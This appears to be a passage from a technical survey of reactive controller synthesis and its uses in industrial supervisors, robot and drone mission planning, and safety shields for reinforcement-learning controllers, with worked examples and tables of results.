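The project uses *supervisory control theory*, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, when computer scientists were developing reactive synthesis. As Yin and colleagues explain, it starts from an explicit model of the plant, in which uncontrollable events represent the environment. A *supervisor* forbids some of the controllable events and leaves the rest open, like a permissive strategy. It must also be *nonblocking*, meaning that the plant can always still complete its task. In the corridor, if B never enters while A is inside, a supervisor only has to stop A from entering while B is inside. It doesn't have to assume that B eventually leaves, only that B might. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) notes that supervisory control has no turns, so the environment may win every race to act first. For systems that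 run forever, *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) connects the nonblocking requirement to *obliging games*, which are harder to solve than the usual games of reactive synthesis. Researchers can still translate problems between the two fields, as *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) describes, though some translations produce supervisors that forbid more than necessary. Ehlers, Lafortune, Tripakis and Vardi compare the fields in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*.

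One of the tunnels is the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a two-tube road tunnel south of Rotterdam that opened in 1969. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) used it to test a synthesis method on a large industrial system. Rijkswaterstaat was still planning a renovation that would replace the tunnel's controller, so the synthesised supervisor was not yet running the tunnel.

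The work on the Swalmen Tunnel also mentions synthesis as part of controller design for Dutch bridges and locks. This is evidence that the method can handle realistic designs, but it doesn't show that a synthesised controller has operated a bridge, lock or tunnel in service.

*A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (2025) covers a complex with two locks and a separate water barrier. An operator controls it on site or from a remote command centre. The gates have paddles that let water in or out, and traffic lights tell ships when they may enter or leave. Each lock and the barrier has its own emergency button, and the lights turn red in an emergency. Engineers would need to state such rules precisely before synthesising a controller.

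### The cases compared

| Case | Players | Main requirement | Size and tool | Result against the existing method | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft power | Controller against component failures | Keep essential buses supplied | 2,049-state controller; TuLiP | No comparison | Simulation |
| Microgrid | Two to seven households | Make cooperation worthwhile | Up to 6.2 million states; PRISM-games | Repair removed the gain from cheating | Analysis of a model |
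| Shared solar power | Several houses | Use solar power well and keep bills low | PRISM | No comparison with an existing controller | Analysis of a model |
| Hydraulic pump | Controller against varying demand | Keep oil within limits, and as low as possible | 14 schedules; UPPAAL Tiga | Up to 33% less oil in the tank | Simulation and formal verification |
| Floor heating | Controller against weather and doors | Stay near target temperatures | 2,048 valve settings; UPPAAL Stratego | Discomfort penalty 36–52% lower; energy use 2–12% lower | Real control hardware with a simulated house |
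| Shared heat pump | Controller against weather | Balance comfort and cost | Six apartments; UPPAAL Stratego | Electricity cost 43% lower | Simulation; enhanced version in several homes |
| Storm-water pond | Controller against rain | No overflow | One pond; UPPAAL Stratego | Safe in simulation; the fixed outlet overflowed in one of ten runs | Simulation |
| Dutch tunnels, bridges and locks | Supervisor against uncontrollable events | Coordinate equipment safely | Large industrial models; supervisor synthesis | No comparison | Controller design |

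Only the microgrid and the shared solar supply had more than two players with their own goals. The two controllers in the split aircraft system served the same overall specification. In the apartments, a single controller balanced the different target temperatures, and the residents were not players in the game.

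## Uses in robots, drones and road vehicles

When a robot works in a building, a designer can treat each room as a state and each of the robot's moves as a step to a neighbouring room. The environment's moves are events that the robot's sensors detect, such as a door closing or a person appearing. The synthesised controller determines which room the robot should head for and what it should do there, and a separate motion controller steers it between rooms.

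A game is useful for controlling a robot when the right next step depends on what happens along the way. If the robot carries out every command perfectly and nothing around it changes, the designer can compute one fixed plan in advance, as Yin and colleagues point out.

### A robot that searches for Nemo

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a robot that moves around a floor plan with 12 regions. It must look for a character called Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search.

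The proposition *s* is true when the robot's sensor detects Nemo, *c* is true when the camera is on, and *r*₁ to *r*₁₂ give the robot's region. In each round the environment sets *s*, and then the robot chooses its next region and camera setting. The task fits the GR(1) form:

| | Assumptions about Nemo | Guarantees by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬*s* | In region 1, 2 or 3, with ¬*c* |
| Safety | G((¬*r*₁ ∧ ¬*r*₃ ∧ ¬*r*₅ ∧ ¬*r*₈) → (X *s* ↔ *s*)): the reading can change only in the four search regions | Move only between neighbouring regions, for example G(*r*₁ → X(*r*₁ ∨ *r*₉)); if X *s*, stay in the same region with the camera on; if not, keep the camera off |
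| Infinitely often | None | GF(*r*₁ ∨ *s*), GF(*r*₃ ∨ *s*), GF(*r*₅ ∨ *s*), GF(*r*₈ ∨ *s*) |

Each recurring guarantee needs the "or *s*". If Nemo stays in region 5 forever, the robot has to stay there too and cannot keep visiting region 1, so no controller could guarantee GF *r*₁ alone.

The game is tiny, with 48 combinations of region, sensor reading and camera setting, of which the rules allow only 16. The camera is off when Nemo is out of sight, which can happen in all 12 regions, and on when Nemo is in view, which can happen only in the four search regions.

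The synthesised controller only selects the next region, so the robot also needs a motion controller for each pair of neighbouring regions. Each motion controller must bring the robot into the next region from any starting point in the current one, without passing through a third. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use an existing method for convex polygonal regions. It maps the polygon onto a disc, solves an equation on the disc that gives a direction of travel at every point, and maps the result back. A robot with more complicated motion, such as a car that can't move sideways, needs different motion controllers, but the game stays the same.

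The robot reads its sensors continually, so it can change its destination halfway across a room. It read them only when it entered a new region in an earlier version of the method. The robot may still have to reach its destination before it can take an action such as switching on a light.

The guarantee assumes perfect sensors and a correct map. If the robot detects Nemo in region 9, where the assumptions rule him out, its controller has no move for that event. The same can happen if someone carries the robot to another room. In either case, the controller will most likely stop with an error.

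A larger example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues has 35 regions and a robot that follows ten rules as it herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places. In the first version of the rules, the robot had to start herding a dog when it saw one, unless it was already herding a cat, and a cat when it saw one, unless it was already herding a mouse. Another rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. A robot that saw both animals at once could not obey all three rules, so the tool produced no controller. The researchers then changed the cat rule so that it gave dogs priority over cats. A programmer who wrote the controller by hand might not have noticed the conflict until both animals appeared.

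On an ordinary desktop computer, their software took a few seconds to produce a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour for one with 50,000. They showed sample runs of the controllers on floor plans but reported no tests on a physical robot.

They also found that writing the formulas takes experience. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes several aids, including structured English, graphical interfaces and large language models that translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic. Other researchers work on tasks that turn out to be unrealisable. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) is about repairing the task through conversation with the user. In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022), the controller's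 moves are the robot's skills, so a repair can change what the robot is able to do.

### Cutting a long drive into short games

A road gives a much larger game than a building with 12 regions. Suppose a one-way street has two lanes, each 30 cells long, and a parked car may block any cell. A game that tracks the vehicle's position and which of the 60 cells are blocked has 60 × 2⁶⁰ states, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. A game that covers only four cells of each lane has 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 states.

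*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) replaces one long game with a series of short ones. A *goal generator* chooses the next intermediate goal, a *trajectory planner* solves the short game of reaching it, and a continuous controller steers the vehicle. The *horizon* is the stretch of road that the short game covers, and it recedes as the vehicle advances.

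A vehicle can win one short game in a way that makes the next one impossible to win. Suppose a barrier separates the two lanes from column 9 onwards, roadworks close the right lane at column 12, and the vehicle can't reverse. It can win the short game "reach column 9" in either lane, but if it does so in the right lane, it will get stuck at the roadworks.

The short games add up to the whole task under three conditions:

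1. The designer sorts the states into numbered sets W₀, W₁, …, Wₚ, where W₀ contains the final goal. Every other set has a target set with a lower number.
2. The designer chooses a condition Φ that holds at the start. In the example, Φ could be "the vehicle is in the left lane from column 9 to column 12".
3. From every state in each set Wⱼ where Φ holds, the controller can reach the target set while obeying all the safety requirements and keeping Φ true.

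Each short game then ends in a state from which the controller can win the next one. Each game also takes the vehicle to a lower-numbered set, so it reaches its final goal after at most p games. If the vehicle must visit several goals repeatedly, the designer needs a numbering for each goal, and the controller switches to the next numbering when the vehicle reaches a goal.

The designer has to check the third condition for every set before the vehicle starts its journey. If the vehicle solved each game only on reaching it, it might already be in a position from which it could not win. The smaller games take less computation to solve, and one solution can serve every stretch of road with the same layout.

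This method can miss controllers. If the only way to the goal first leads away from it, a numbering based on distance makes some short games unwinnable, even though the controller could win the long game. The designer then has to choose a longer horizon or a different numbering.

Other papers divide the game differently. *Towards Safe Locomotion Navigation in Partially Observable Environments with Uneven Terrain* (2020) uses two games to plan a walking robot's movement. The first, played on a coarse grid with an obstacle as a possibly hostile opponent, determines which area the robot should enter next. The second, played on a fine grid, determines the actions that take the robot there. Dathathri (2017), in *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis*, identifies a class of GR(1) games that a solver can split into parts and solve in parallel.

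### A drone and its operator

In a game used to synthesise a drone's controller, the opponent may be the drone's human operator. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, cite an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft. Its operator told it to taxi at 6 knots, but the mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway and crashed.

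In one model, a drone surveys a road network with six waypoints. The drone chooses most of its own route, while the operator steers the camera. If an image is poor, the operator asks the drone to circle the waypoint again. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator can also choose the next road. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

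The drone has 63 possible positions: the six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. Feng and colleagues first assigned a probability to each of the operator's choices. This makes the model a *Markov decision process*, a stochastic game with one player. With the operator's workload and fatigue included, the model had around 60,000 states. They had no data on real operators, so they invented figures that matched general trends in research on human performance.

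In one version, the operator gets a good image 90% of the time when the workload is low and 80% when it is high. After ten images, fatigue multiplies both rates by 0.7. A fresh operator therefore needs about 1.2 attempts per image on average, and a tired one about 1.7. The extra half attempt means an extra half circle, which takes 5 time units, compared with 60 for a stretch of road. This helps explain why fatigue affected the results less than the operator's choice of roads did.

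The operator's habits also changed the best route. The drone needed 8 units of fuel to visit three of the waypoints if the operator always avoided restricted zones, but 5 if the operator was willing to cross one.

A mission with two aims usually has no single best plan, because improving one result makes the other worse. The *Pareto curve* shows the best available combinations of the two results. For the same three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units but entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040 time units. An operator can pick a point on the curve, and the software synthesises a plan that achieves it.

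Feng and colleagues then made the operator a second player who can choose any road at a checkpoint and any angle at a waypoint. They wanted a plan that would work without predicting each choice, though they did not expect operators to be hostile. This model was too cautious, because the operator could send the drone round the same three checkpoints for ever. So they added a probability that the operator lets the drone choose the road. If this probability is 1/4, the drone chooses at one checkpoint visit in four on average, so the operator can delay the mission but not block it for ever. Designers could estimate this one number from training flights more easily than a separate probability for every road.

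These results come from solving the model, without a real drone or operator. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, uses a stochastic game in which an attacker feeds a drone false position data to lead it off course, and the operator occasionally checks the drone's location. The researchers also ran testbed experiments with human participants to identify the strategies people use for these checks.

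Operators may also take over completely. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) considers controllers that work with a pilot or driver. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018) covers robots whose operators can assign new tasks or override the steering, and tests the method in simulations and experiments.

### Urban driving with several objectives

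Feng and colleagues handled games with several objectives using a method that Chen, Kwiatkowska, Simaitis and Wiltsche had applied to urban driving in 2013. In the driving problem, a single strategy has to get a car to its destination quickly and avoid accidents, whatever other road users do.

Suppose the main road takes 10 minutes with an accident risk of 0.3%, and the back streets take 16 minutes with a risk of 0.1%. These figures assume the worst behaviour by other drivers. The designer wants an average of at most 13 minutes and a risk of at most 0.2%. The main road is too risky and the back streets are too slow, but a car that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin meets both limits exactly. If the designer lowers the time limit to 12 minutes, the car must take the main road at least two-thirds of the time to be fast enough, but at most half the time to be safe enough. No strategy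 meets both limits, even though the car can meet either one separately.

The method approximates the Pareto curve at every state by working backwards, as in ordinary value iteration. It has to find a set of achievable combinations for each state instead of one number, so solving these games takes more computation.

### Tasks that end

A patrol may continue indefinitely, but a robot arm that packs a box should finish. *LTL over finite traces*, or LTLf, applies the operators of LTL to runs that end. G φ means φ holds at every moment in the run, and F φ means φ holds at some moment in the run. X φ is false at the last moment because there is no next one.

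Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite runs. GF φ requires that, at every moment, φ holds then or later. On an infinite run, this means that φ holds infinitely often, but on a finite run it means only that φ holds at the last moment. LTLf, which is interpreted over finite runs, is therefore unsuitable for specifying patrols, in which a robot must keep returning to the same places.

LTLf synthesis is simpler because an automaton for finite runs only has to read a finite input and accept or reject it. A tool translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and combines it with the arena. The controller must reach an accepting state, so the solver can use the attractor computation for reachability. The worst-case complexity is still doubly exponential, but the tool avoids the difficult translation into parity automata.

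*Co-safe LTL* is an alternative that keeps infinite runs but allows only formulas whose satisfaction can be confirmed from a finite beginning of the run. As Yin and colleagues explain, it excludes the operator "always" (G). To ask a robot to deliver a cup without spilling it, a designer can write F *delivered* ∧ G ¬*spilt* in LTLf. In co-safe LTL, the designer has to write ¬*spilt* U (*delivered* ∧ ¬*spilt*), which places no limits on what happens after the delivery.

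Lydia Kavraki, Morteza Lahijanian, Moshe Vardi and their colleagues have used LTLf for robot arms that share a workspace with people. Suppose an arm has to put a red block and a blue block in a tray, and the other player is a person who may take one block out after each of the arm's moves. If the person can do this without limit, the arm can't win, because the person can remove the first block every time.

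If the person instead intervenes at most three times, the game has 32 states, one for each combination of the four block arrangements, the number of interventions left (zero to three) and the player who moves next. The arm wins in at most five moves, two to put the blocks in the tray and one to make up for each intervention. The task ends as soon as both blocks are in the tray, so the person can't undo the last move. The guarantee depends on the limit, since a fourth intervention can delay the arm further.

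An arm also needs a collision-free path for every move, and the discrete game may include moves for which no such path exists. *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (Bhatia, Maly and colleagues, 2011) deals with this problem for mobile robots that have no opponent. A high-level planner proposes a route, a low-level planner tries out possible motions along it, and the high-level planner uses the results to choose better routes.

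### Several robots

The number of states grows quickly when one game covers several robots. In a building with 35 regions, two robots have 35² = 1,225 combinations of positions, and four have about 1.5 million.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoid this by synthesising a controller for each robot separately and treating the other robots as part of its environment. In a second version of the Nemo task, Robot 1 searches for Nemo and sends a message when it finds him. Robot 2 waits for a message, goes to the region it names and turns on a light. Robot 2's game needs only four message signals in place of Robot 1's position, and the resulting controller has 55 states. The game includes the assumption that Robot 2 receives at most one message at a time. Robot 1 satisfies this assumption because it sends a message only about the region it is in.

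Synthesising a separate controller for each robot works when the robots can act at different times. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that such controllers can't easily guarantee that two robots enter a room at exactly the same moment.

The two robots also have compatible tasks. According to Tumova and colleagues, a designer can either divide one team task among the robots or give each robot its own task and add rules for coordination. If these separate tasks conflict, each robot may be unable to complete its own in the worst case, where the others act against it, as with the two vehicles in the corridor.

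Research on robots with competing goals is less developed. Yin and colleagues exclude games between such robots from their survey and assume that all the controlled robots share one overall objective. The examples with separate goals are mostly small simulations, such as one in which two robots swap corners of a grid. Anand and colleagues know of only limited work on concurrent games in robot planning.

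### Planning again at every step

Many robots plan without a game. They predict what will happen next, plan for that prediction, and replan when something unexpected happens. *Model predictive control* replans continuously. The controller finds the best sequence of actions for the next few seconds, carries out the first one, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

The planner may also handle temporal requirements. Tumova and colleagues describe *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities to LTL. STL gives each planned path a number called its *robustness*. For example, if a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall for 10 seconds, a path that comes no closer than 0.7 metres has a robustness of 0.2. A path whose closest point is 0.4 metres from the wall has a robustness of −0.1 and breaks the requirement. The planner looks for the path with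 the highest robustness.

A planner can find this path by adding yes-or-no variables to the optimisation problem. For "reach the charger within 10 seconds", a planner that divides time into 0.1-second steps needs about 100 variables, one for each moment at which the robot might arrive. This method finds the best path if the motion and the other constraints have a suitable form, but it can be slow for long or complicated tasks. Alternatively, the planner can approximate robustness by a smooth function and improve the path gradually. This is faster and works for more complicated robots, but it may produce a mediocre path and often needs a good first guess.

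Neither calculation includes an opponent, which can lead to a crash in the corridor. Suppose A replans on every turn, predicts that B will wait while A is inside, and enters the empty corridor. If B then drives in, they crash before A can replan. A controller synthesised without assumptions about B avoids this crash by never entering. But if B's driver always waits, only the replanning vehicle gets through.

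A short planning horizon can also lead a robot into a dead end, like the vehicle in the right lane before the roadworks. Receding-horizon synthesis plans only a short distance ahead too, but the condition Φ ensures that the vehicle can always continue. A designer using model predictive control can add a similar condition, but must then prove that the controller can maintain it.

Replanning is most useful when the designer can't list in advance everything that may happen, such as changes to the map, unexpected human behaviour and failed parts. A synthesised controller can respond only to the events in its model, and solving the whole game again may take too long. Some researchers therefore repair the affected part of a strategy and keep the rest. Tumova and colleagues consider the balance between preparing for events in advance and responding as they occur an open question. Preparing for every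 event can require too much computation and make the robot overly cautious, while a robot that waits for an event before responding may have no safe response left.

In a 2025 experiment, robots moved an object without an engine by bumping into it, on a physical platform that imitates two-dimensional free-floating motion in space. The object had to reach three regions and a goal, in any order. The researchers computed the whole sequence of impacts in advance by optimisation, not by solving a game. Their simple model of the impacts didn't match the real ones exactly, so the robots had to replan and correct their motion during the run.

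Optimisation can also take the worst case into account. Verhagen and colleagues (2024) calculated the strongest disturbance under which an underwater vehicle is still certain to complete its task, and how to steer the vehicle. The operator can compare this limit with the current in the water and decide whether to launch.

Many recent systems combine these methods. A synthesised controller chooses the next room or task, and a planner or model predictive controller works out the motion. The overall guarantee holds only if this lower layer can carry out every move the game allows.

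## Shields that correct learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a learner produces a controller by trying actions, receiving a reward after each one, and adjusting its strategy to collect more reward over time. This works for many tasks that are too large for synthesis, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished controller is safe, and the learner may cause accidents during training. Designers often subtract a penalty for each accident, but a strategy that causes accidents may still earn more reward overall. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner to visit checkpoints near a simulated gravity well without crashing into it. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, its final strategy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, because the rewards for reaching checkpoints outweighed the penalties.

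A *shield* is a synthesised component that monitors another controller and corrects only its unsafe actions. Its designer needs only the safety part of the specification and can leave speed, comfort and energy use to the learner. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to learned controllers.

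### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield in four steps:

1. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment. It can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
2. A tool combines this model with the safety requirement to make a safety game.
3. A solver computes the winning region.
4. For each state, the tool lists the actions that keep the play in the winning region whatever the environment does next. These are the safe actions.

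Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill it to the limit. The learner must save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in an unknown way, but the shield's model can omit this.

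A *pre-action* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. This list is the most permissive strategy of the safety game, so the method resembles learning inside a safe strategy with UPPAAL Stratego. A *post-action* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it can protect a controller that no longer learns. The learner can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

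With a post-action shield, the designer has to decide what reward the learner receives when the shield replaces an unsafe action. A penalty discourages unsafe choices but may not eliminate them. Giving the learner the reward earned by the replacement action does not discourage them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

Both types of shield have *minimal interference*: they block an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards. If we assume in the turn-based corridor that B never enters while A is inside, A's shield only stops A from entering while B is inside, as a supervisor would. It lets A stay in the corridor for ever, so the learner's reward has to encourage A to leave. Without the assumption, the shield leaves the learner no choice of action.

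### Guessing what the controller meant

A shield that replaces an action may have no information about the controller's goal. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller sets the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights for the two roads must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.

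Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns the highway's light green too. The shield could turn both lights red or keep only the farm road's light green. Which outputs are correct at the next step depends on which of these the controller should have produced. The shield therefore keeps track of both possibilities until the controller's later outputs rule one out.

Bloem and colleagues look for a shield that changes the output for at most k steps in a row after a violation, starting with k = 1 and increasing k if necessary. If the controller makes another mistake during this recovery period, the shield still enforces safety but no longer tries to keep its corrections small. For some requirements, no k is large enough. Suppose a controller must either always keep signal 1 on and signal 2 off, or always keep signal 1 off. If the controller starts with both signals on, the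 shield has to pick one option, and the controller may then follow the other for ever.

Their tool produced the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second. The shield corrected two bugs that the researchers had planted in a controller, changing the output for one step each time. The researchers also ran the tool on nine sets of requirements from the AMBA bus arbiter. Six took between 0.1 seconds and four minutes, and the other three had not finished after an hour.

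### The first experiments with learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation:

| Task | What the shield prevented | Synthesis time | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Collisions; in one grid, staying too long on a bomb | 2 and 0.6 seconds | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
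| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen; surfacing too early without divers | Not reported | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | The learner found the best strategy sooner |

Penalising learners for corrected actions sometimes hurt their learning. In the larger grid world, the only learner that found the best route submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections. The grid worlds were an easy test for shields because the researchers had exact models of them.

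### Shields that allow some risk

An ordinary shield blocks every action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely, which may leave the controller with almost no actions to choose from. A *probabilistic shield* blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold is often relative to the safest available action. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the safest strategy has a 10% risk of harm, and a shield with a factor of 1/2 allows any action after which the controller can still keep the risk at or below 20%.

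*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such shields don't limit the total risk. In its example, the controller twice chooses between a harmless action and one that adds a 10% risk, and then takes a last step with an unavoidable 10% risk. Either risky action alone raises the total risk to 19%. This is less than twice the unavoidable 10%, so a shield with a factor of 1/2 allows each of them. A controller that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%. The relative threshold can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, twice its risk is still zero, so the shield blocks every risky action.

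They also proved that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe controller unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the controller to one of two rooms, each of which offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. A controller that chooses disaster in only one room meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both is certain to cause a disaster. When the controller chooses disaster in the left room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the right one, so it must either override a controller that may be safe or allow one that may be unsafe.

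One solution is to fix in advance which risks the shield will allow. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add choices from the controller's past runs, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. They can do this *offline*, from a log of earlier runs, or *online*, between one run and the next. The following results are for a delivery drone whose controller ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%:

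| Shield | Risk of an accident | Share of the controller's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold, with a fixed margin | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The threshold shield changed nothing here, although the drone exceeded the limit. On the abstract model, which had 1,859 states, the online shield handled about 700 choices per second, compared with 2,700 for the ordinary shield, and used 432 megabytes of extra memory. On a model with 87,000 states, the online shield handled about 900 choices per second.

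Alternatively, the controller can declare its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the controller has a risk budget, which it divides among the possible next states at each step. The average of these shares, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current budget. In the example with two rooms, the controller could assign a budget of 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield would then block disaster in the right room. However, the learner must also learn how to divide the budget, not only how to act. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also guarantees a limit on the total risk, warns that the larger set of states and actions may slow down learning.

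### Shields for several agents

A central shield checks the combined actions of all agents. It has to communicate with every agent at each step, and the number of possible combined actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Giving each agent its own shield avoids both problems, but shields that are correct individually can conflict with each other.

Suppose both vehicles are waiting to enter the concurrent corridor. If each vehicle's shield assumes that the other will wait, both shields allow entry and the vehicles may crash. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other vehicle does, neither vehicle ever enters. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use the same pattern in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show that overly cautious separate shields can rule out the best joint action even when it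 is safe.

They describe an earlier method by Melcer and colleagues that splits a central shield into local ones. It starts with a safe combination of actions and allows an agent another action only if every resulting combination is safe. In the corridor, it could start with both vehicles waiting and then allow A to enter, but it could not then also allow B to enter from the same state.

Shields can also rely on one another's guarantees. If B's shield guarantees that B will wait whenever both vehicles are waiting, A's shield can let A enter. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) orders the agents so that each shield relies only on guarantees from earlier agents, and the agents don't need to communicate while they run. Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on one another in a circle. To make this sound, their algorithm checks the whole set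 of guarantees at once and keeps only states from which the shields can fulfil all of them. The learners then try different sets of guarantees that passed this check and favour the one that earns the team the most reward.

### When nobody has a model

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of their models. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and argue that it is unavoidable, because a shield can't identify unsafe actions without some model of their effects. In their construction, the controller automatically wins any play in which the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Models also take work to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields have seen limited use because they require expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. It offers ready-made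 models for a popular set of grid worlds.

One solution is to learn the model from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample the results of each action in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability. They design the shield as if an opponent could set the probabilities to any values within these ranges. The safety guarantee holds if all the ranges contain the true values, which they do with 95% confidence.

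They compared this shield with one that used only the most likely value of each probability. The simpler shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The cautious shield met the requirement but earned less when data was scarce. In one version of Pacman, however, small samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. They measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, which is too few to detect small risks, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

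This method needs a simulator, since trying every action on a real machine would cause the accidents that the shield should prevent. Brorholt and colleagues instead learn the probabilities while the controller trains, and normally recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer only has to specify which states can follow each action. Their standard shield allows actions after which the controller can keep the estimated risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

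They tested models with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each experiment 100 times. At the gravity well, the final strategies had these results:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned model, 25 steps ahead | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned model, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned model, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

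Having to learn the model reduced the reward by more than half at about the same level of safety. A shield can also miss danger altogether if it looks only a short way ahead. One test offered a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead produced strategies that were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. Looking at least 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero.

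Recomputing the shield more often did not always help. In a task where an ant has to walk round a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −10.74 and 9.7% unsafe episodes, compared with a reward of 6.17 and 3.7% unsafe episodes when updating every 1,500. Each update can change which actions are available, and the learner then has to adapt. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe after training. The shield mostly fell back on the safest actions it could find, because learning how the other aircraft moved took more data.

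A cautious shield can also prevent the learner from finding out that an unfamiliar action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner pick a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. This produces the missing data, but the shield then does not fully protect the learner during training.

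## How far synthesis scales

Synthesis can run out of time or memory while building the game or solving it. It is harder when the controller sees only part of the state, and when several controllers have different views, no algorithm works in every case. Late in 2026, researchers proved that solving a game takes far less time in the worst case than earlier proofs had guaranteed. For most engineering problems, though, the size of the game matters more than the difficulty of solving it.

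### The size of the game

A model with k yes-or-no variables can have 2ᵏ states. If v vehicles took turns at the corridor, the arena would need v × 2ᵛ states to represent each vehicle's position and whose turn it is. That is 8 states for two vehicles, 10,240 for ten, about 21 million for twenty and about 32 billion for thirty. A solver that processed a million states per second would take 21 seconds with twenty vehicles and nine hours with thirty.

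The automaton for an LTL formula of length ℓ can multiply this number by roughly 2^(2^ℓ). LTL synthesis is *complete* for doubly exponential time, which means that it can be solved in that time and is as hard as any other problem that can. Some of these problems provably need more than singly exponential time, so any solver for LTL synthesis does too.

That result concerns the worst formulas, such as the one that compares a query with all earlier codes. Many industrial specifications are long lists of short conditions, each with a small automaton. Even for these, the variables still contribute 2ᵏ states, as they do in GR(1).

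### Solving parity games before 2026

Tools for full LTL usually reduce the problem to a parity game. As Asadi and Chatterjee note, parity games can express every objective that a finite automaton can recognise, so how long they take to solve matters for all such specifications.

The bound for Zielonka's recursion is exponential in d, the largest number on any state. Researchers had long suspected that a much faster algorithm existed. Whoever wins a parity game has a memoryless winning strategy, and a program can check such a strategy quickly, so the right answer always has a short proof. Most natural problems with this property also have a polynomial-time algorithm.

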